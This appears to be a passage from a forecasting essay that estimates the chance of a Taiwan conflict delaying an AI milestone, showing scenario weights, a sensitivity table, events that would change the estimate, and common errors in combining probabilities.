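The probability that a conflict comes first is 14% in the central estimate, 7% in the low one and 25% in the high one. Half of the 14% comes from the slow scenario, which has only a fifth of the total weight. A forecaster who leaves out slow AI progress because it seems unlikely would therefore miss much of the risk.

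The chance of a conflict that delays the milestone by more than a year is much smaller, at 4%. This figure uses the table of delays, in which 70% of invasions and 5% of quarantines and blockades cause a delay that long. It applies those shares to the middle and slow scenarios and assumes no such delay in the fast one. The low and high estimates give 2% and 7%. The 4% is more useful than the 14% for planning around AI dates, because most of the conflicts in the 14% would delay AI by less than six months.

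### What would change the weight

People with different views of AI get quite different answers from the same yearly risks within each scenario. In the next table, the first forecaster gives the fast, middle and slow scenarios probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%. The 65% is at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The last forecaster gives them 10%, 45% and 45%.

| View of AI | Low conflict risk | Central | High conflict risk |
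|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fast | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| As in the example | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| Mostly slow | 12% | 22% | 38% |

Reporting only "14%" hides both sources of disagreement. It is better to publish the yearly risks and the AI weights, so that readers can replace the ones they reject.

The weight could rise if 2027 ends with neither a conflict nor the AI milestone. The fast scenario would then be ruled out, leaving the middle and slow scenarios with weights of 69% and 31%. With four and fourteen years left in those scenarios and a conflict risk of 3% a year, the chance that a conflict comes before the milestone would be 19%, up from 14%. It would rise because AI is expected later, even though the yearly risk of a conflict is unchanged.

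Taiwan's election in January 2028 would justify another revision. If the result led a forecaster to expect a yearly risk of 5% instead of 3% from then on, the chance of a conflict in the middle scenario would rise from 13% to 20%. If the expected risk fell to 1.5%, the chance would fall to 7%. If China boarded merchant ships, that would be a reason to raise the weight of a quarantine sooner. Reliable advanced packaging in Arizona would be a reason to shorten the delays, even if the risk of war stayed the same.

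### Common errors

Adding the probabilities of nested events counts some outcomes twice. In 2025, Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a blockade and a 30% chance of an invasion before 2030. Adding them gives a 70% chance of conflict, but if every invasion includes a blockade, the total is only 40%. This error usually shows up as weights that add up to more than 100%, or as a "no conflict" scenario that looks surprisingly unlikely.

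Some AI forecasts already allow for a war, so adjusting them for war again counts it twice. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of war lowered the chance of AGI from 60% to 57%. Someone who mistakes the 57% for a peacetime forecast and repeats the adjustment gets 54%. This error is easiest to make with "all-things-considered" forecasts, which may or may not include a war. Plain extrapolations of past progress, like most of the methods in Lifland and colleagues' update, don't include a new war, so adjusting them is appropriate.

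One error is to combine the probability of one event with the effect of another. In the central estimate, the expected loss of chips is 8.4% × 5.4 months for quarantines and blockades, plus 5.6% × 33.6 months for invasions, or about 2.3 months. Applying the invasion's loss to the whole 14% gives 4.7 months, twice as much. Using the invasion's probability with the blockade's loss gives only 0.3 months. This error can be found by checking whether the source of the probability and the source of the delay describe the same event. For example, a Polymarket price that includes Kinmen doesn't match a delay that assumes TSMC is destroyed.
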